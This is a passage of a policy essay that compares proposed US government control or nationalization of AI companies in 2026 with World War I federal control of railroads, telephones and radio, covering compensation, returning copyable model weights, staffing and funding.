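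*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation, but the government also got new safeguards and a promise of closer cooperation in under three weeks, so the order was hardly a failure from its point of view.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a general release in July, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article notes that an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but argues that the government had created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

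The executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August, and it was still secret in mid-October, according to Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), former government lawyer Brian Egan calls the controls on Anthropic "unprecedented." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning.

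Federal control of the railroads had more safeguards than the export-control order on Anthropic. The Federal Control Act was public, promised the owners rent, and set an end date. The export-control order left Anthropic in possession of its business, so it provided no rent to make up for the lost sales.

### Arguments for and against state control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "soft nationalization" is already under way in the United States, with the government gaining control of AI companies through many partial measures while leaving them in private hands. It predicts that the government will first require companies to report on their models and let officials test them, then set conditions on who may use the most dangerous ones. Later, the government will bring the companies into classified work and claim priority on their computing power.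 A full takeover would come only after a crisis, or if the earlier measures failed.

According to the article, the government would prefer this route because AI companies depend on contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy, and because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. The article predicts that the companies will end up like defense contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state. A very dangerous new capability, a Chinese breakthrough or the military's growing dependence on AI could change this.

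Railroad history gives this argument some support. The ICC's emergency powers gave Roosevelt less reason to take over the railroads in World War II, but those powers outlasted federal control by decades. If soft nationalization follows the same pattern, its partial measures could be harder to reverse than a formal takeover, because there would be no property to return and perhaps no deadline for ending control.

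In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for permanent public ownership if the companies fail. They argue that AI companies may never make enough money to satisfy investors, because models are expensive to train, newer ones replace them within months, and competitors give similar models away. They want the government to turn the failed companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. They think public owners could make the models more transparent and direct them toward the public's needs. Schneier and Sanders would not pay off executives and investors, and would bring researchers' salaries into line with the civil service.

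Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that a public bailout of the industry should lead to public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent government stake in large AI companies, whether or not the industry crashes. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that taking half of a company's stock without paying for it would probably violate the Constitution's requirement of just compensation.

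A market crash would remove much of that difficulty by letting the government buy the companies cheaply. But price was not the main obstacle in 1919, when Congress gave up on buying even the relatively cheap telephone system. Schneier and Sanders would have to persuade Congress that public ownership was desirable as well as affordable.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposed all these forms of control in June 2026, including partial government stakes. He argues that competition finds good ideas better than officials can, and that companies under government control put their effort into pleasing politicians. He also fears that a government with power over AI companies would use that power to influence their models' output. He would rather address AI's problems through taxes and regulations that apply broadly.

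Thierer points out that past regulation of American communications protected monopolies from competition. Burleson's support for telephone mergers fits that criticism fairly well. The railroads are a harder case for Thierer, because unified control helped end a freight jam that competing companies had failed to clear. But the law had discouraged those companies from cooperating, so the jam is also an argument for changing bad rules before taking over an industry.

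### An emergency without an armistice

Published comparisons between AI and the World War I takeovers are loose. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means* (2026) places World War I in a long line of federal takeovers. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* compares AI to the railroads of 1862, which received public land, and argues that companies building AI infrastructure with public money should have to open it to everyone on fair terms. The more detailed comparison below is an inference from the history, except where it cites a writer.

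The armistice made it obvious that the wartime emergency was ending, even though the country was still legally at war. Some AI emergencies could end almost as clearly. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after eighteen days, once Anthropic had dealt with a specific flaw. But officials might take control because AI had become too dangerous for private companies to manage, or because China was catching up. Neither problem would have a natural end comparable to an armistice, since companies would keep developing more capable models.

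A law could set a calendar date instead, but that may not be enough to end emergency control. The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The deadlines of 1918 helped end federal control because Congress did not want to extend it. If most members thought the danger from AI was continuing, they could renew emergency control repeatedly.

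With an end date, supporters of control would still have to win a vote to extend it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict AI models, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the President. Court review would be a weak check if judges let the President decide whether control was needed, as the Supreme Court did with the telephone lines.

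### Rent for a fast-growing company

The government could lease AI companies as it leased the railroads, but it would need a different formula for the rent. A three-year average of past income suited the railroads, an old industry, better than it would suit a fast-growing one. Suppose an AI company lost $6 billion in one year and $3 billion in the next, then made $3 billion in the third. Its average income would be a loss of $2 billion, so the formula would give the owners nothing just as the business became profitable.

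The railroad law made an exception for companies whose recent improvements had not yet paid off, and a similar law for AI companies would have to make that exception the general rule. AT&T's contract would not be a much better model, because a promise to cover a company's usual dividends would give little to a young company that had paid none.

The government could base the rent on the company's market value, but that value would already reflect investors' reaction to the threat of a takeover. A dispute over the value of a short coal line kept the ICC in court until 1929. The owners of an AI company would have far more money at stake, and there would be much less agreement about what their property was worth.

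### Giving back something the government can copy

When the government returned the railroads and telephone lines, it no longer had them, because they were physical property. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The government could return the weights to the company and still keep an exact copy.

A government might have strong reasons to keep a copy of an AI model it had taken over. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that had come to depend on a model would not want to delete it just because the emergency had ended. Legal title helped the railroads' owners get their property back, but it would be much less useful to a company that could not tell whether anyone had kept a copy of its model.

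Know-how would be even harder to return. If the government made rival companies work together, their researchers would learn each other's methods, and no law could make them forget. The railroads were slow to get back even their scattered freight cars, which were marked with their owners' names.

Patents are the closest comparison from World War I. Radio manufacturers could use one another's inventions during the war, but the inventors kept their patents. A law on AI could similarly require the government to delete its copies or pay for continued use, and limit how companies used what they had learned from rivals. Such a law would be much harder to enforce than a rule about locomotives.

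Rapid progress would reduce the commercial damage. If Schneier and Sanders are right that models lose their value within months, a company might not care much about an old copy. But the security problem would remain, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid would still be dangerous after a better one came out.

Rapid progress would also make it harder to return the company in good condition. The government could preserve a railroad by spending enough on maintenance, but an AI company's models would be badly out of date if the government returned them unchanged after twenty-six months, the time it kept the railroads. To preserve the company's position, the government would have to keep developing new models throughout the emergency, which would make little sense if it had taken control because new models were dangerous.

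### Managers and researchers

The government would depend on an AI company's own staff at least as much as it depended on the railroads' managers. McAdoo's rule that senior officials had to resign from their companies seems better for AI than Burleson's looser approach, since an executive who still answered to the shareholders would have divided loyalties. But the rule works only if people are willing to work for the government.

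An AI company's engineers might not stay after a government takeover. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points out that the government would have to compete with very rich companies for scarce engineers. The Railroad Administration had to raise wages sharply to keep its mechanics. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave rather than take civil service pay. A public laboratory with years to recruit replacements might be able to tolerate those departures, but in an emergency the government could lose the people who understood the models it had just taken over.

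Security rules could make the shortage worse. The June order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. Burleson avoided this problem by leaving every telephone employee in place, even though he had warned about spies. A government that took AI security more seriously would have to either remove skilled people or trust them.

Officials would also need advice from companies with interests of their own. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the order against Anthropic, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Burleson's reliance on industry executives carried a similar risk. Amazon's report may have been entirely justified, but the government would need enough experts of its own to check such reports. Anthropic has promised to provide staff and computing power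 for government testing, which would help but would also make the testers partly dependent on the company they were testing.

### Paying for new data centers and models

The comparison holds for funding, because AI needs even more constant investment than the railroads did. When a Senate filibuster held up the Railroad Administration's money in 1919, the agency could put off its bills. An AI company under government control would have to keep paying for chips, electricity and data centers, so a similar delay in Congress could stop its work within weeks.

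Like the Railroad Administration, a temporary operator of an AI company would have little reason to invest for the long term, so it might put off building new data centers. It might be more willing to train new models, because a successful model has to earn back its cost quickly anyway. The company could then come out of federal control with up-to-date models but too little computing power to develop the next ones.

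Emergency control of AI would be easier in one respect than control of the railroads, which the government had to take over whole because the tracks, trains and crews were useful only together. AI companies often rent their computing power from cloud providers, so officials could secure it through the priority rules in the Defense Production Act without taking possession of anything. This is another reason to expect partial measures before a full takeover.

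### When the aim is to slow things down

AI meets none of Janson and Yoo's conditions for successful government operation: stable technology, clear risks and little need for new investment. Those conditions are a good warning against the government running an AI company for long, but they are weaker evidence about brief control in an emergency. The Post Office ran the telephones for only a year, which was too short to show how its control would have affected innovation. The Navy ran radio for almost three years, and radio became more reliable during that time.

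The rule also assumes that the government wants the industry to grow. Wilson took the railroads to get more freight to the ships. In June 2026 the government wanted fewer people to use two AI models, and in a worse emergency it might want a company to stop training new ones, so slower development would be part of the purpose. Thierer would still object that the United States could fall behind its rivals, and the country would have to weigh that risk against the danger it was trying to prevent.

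For this kind of emergency, the Navy's control of radio is a better comparison than federal control of the railroads. The Navy could close the stations it did not want, it did not need the owners to keep investing, and inspectors could see an antenna from the street.

Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can copy them, and taking over the company later would not bring them back. Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points. Large data centers and advanced chips are the most obvious candidates, since they are physical and hard to replace. But to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, a government would have to act before the weights got out, and it would therefore have much less evidence to act on than Wilson had when he took over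 the railroads.
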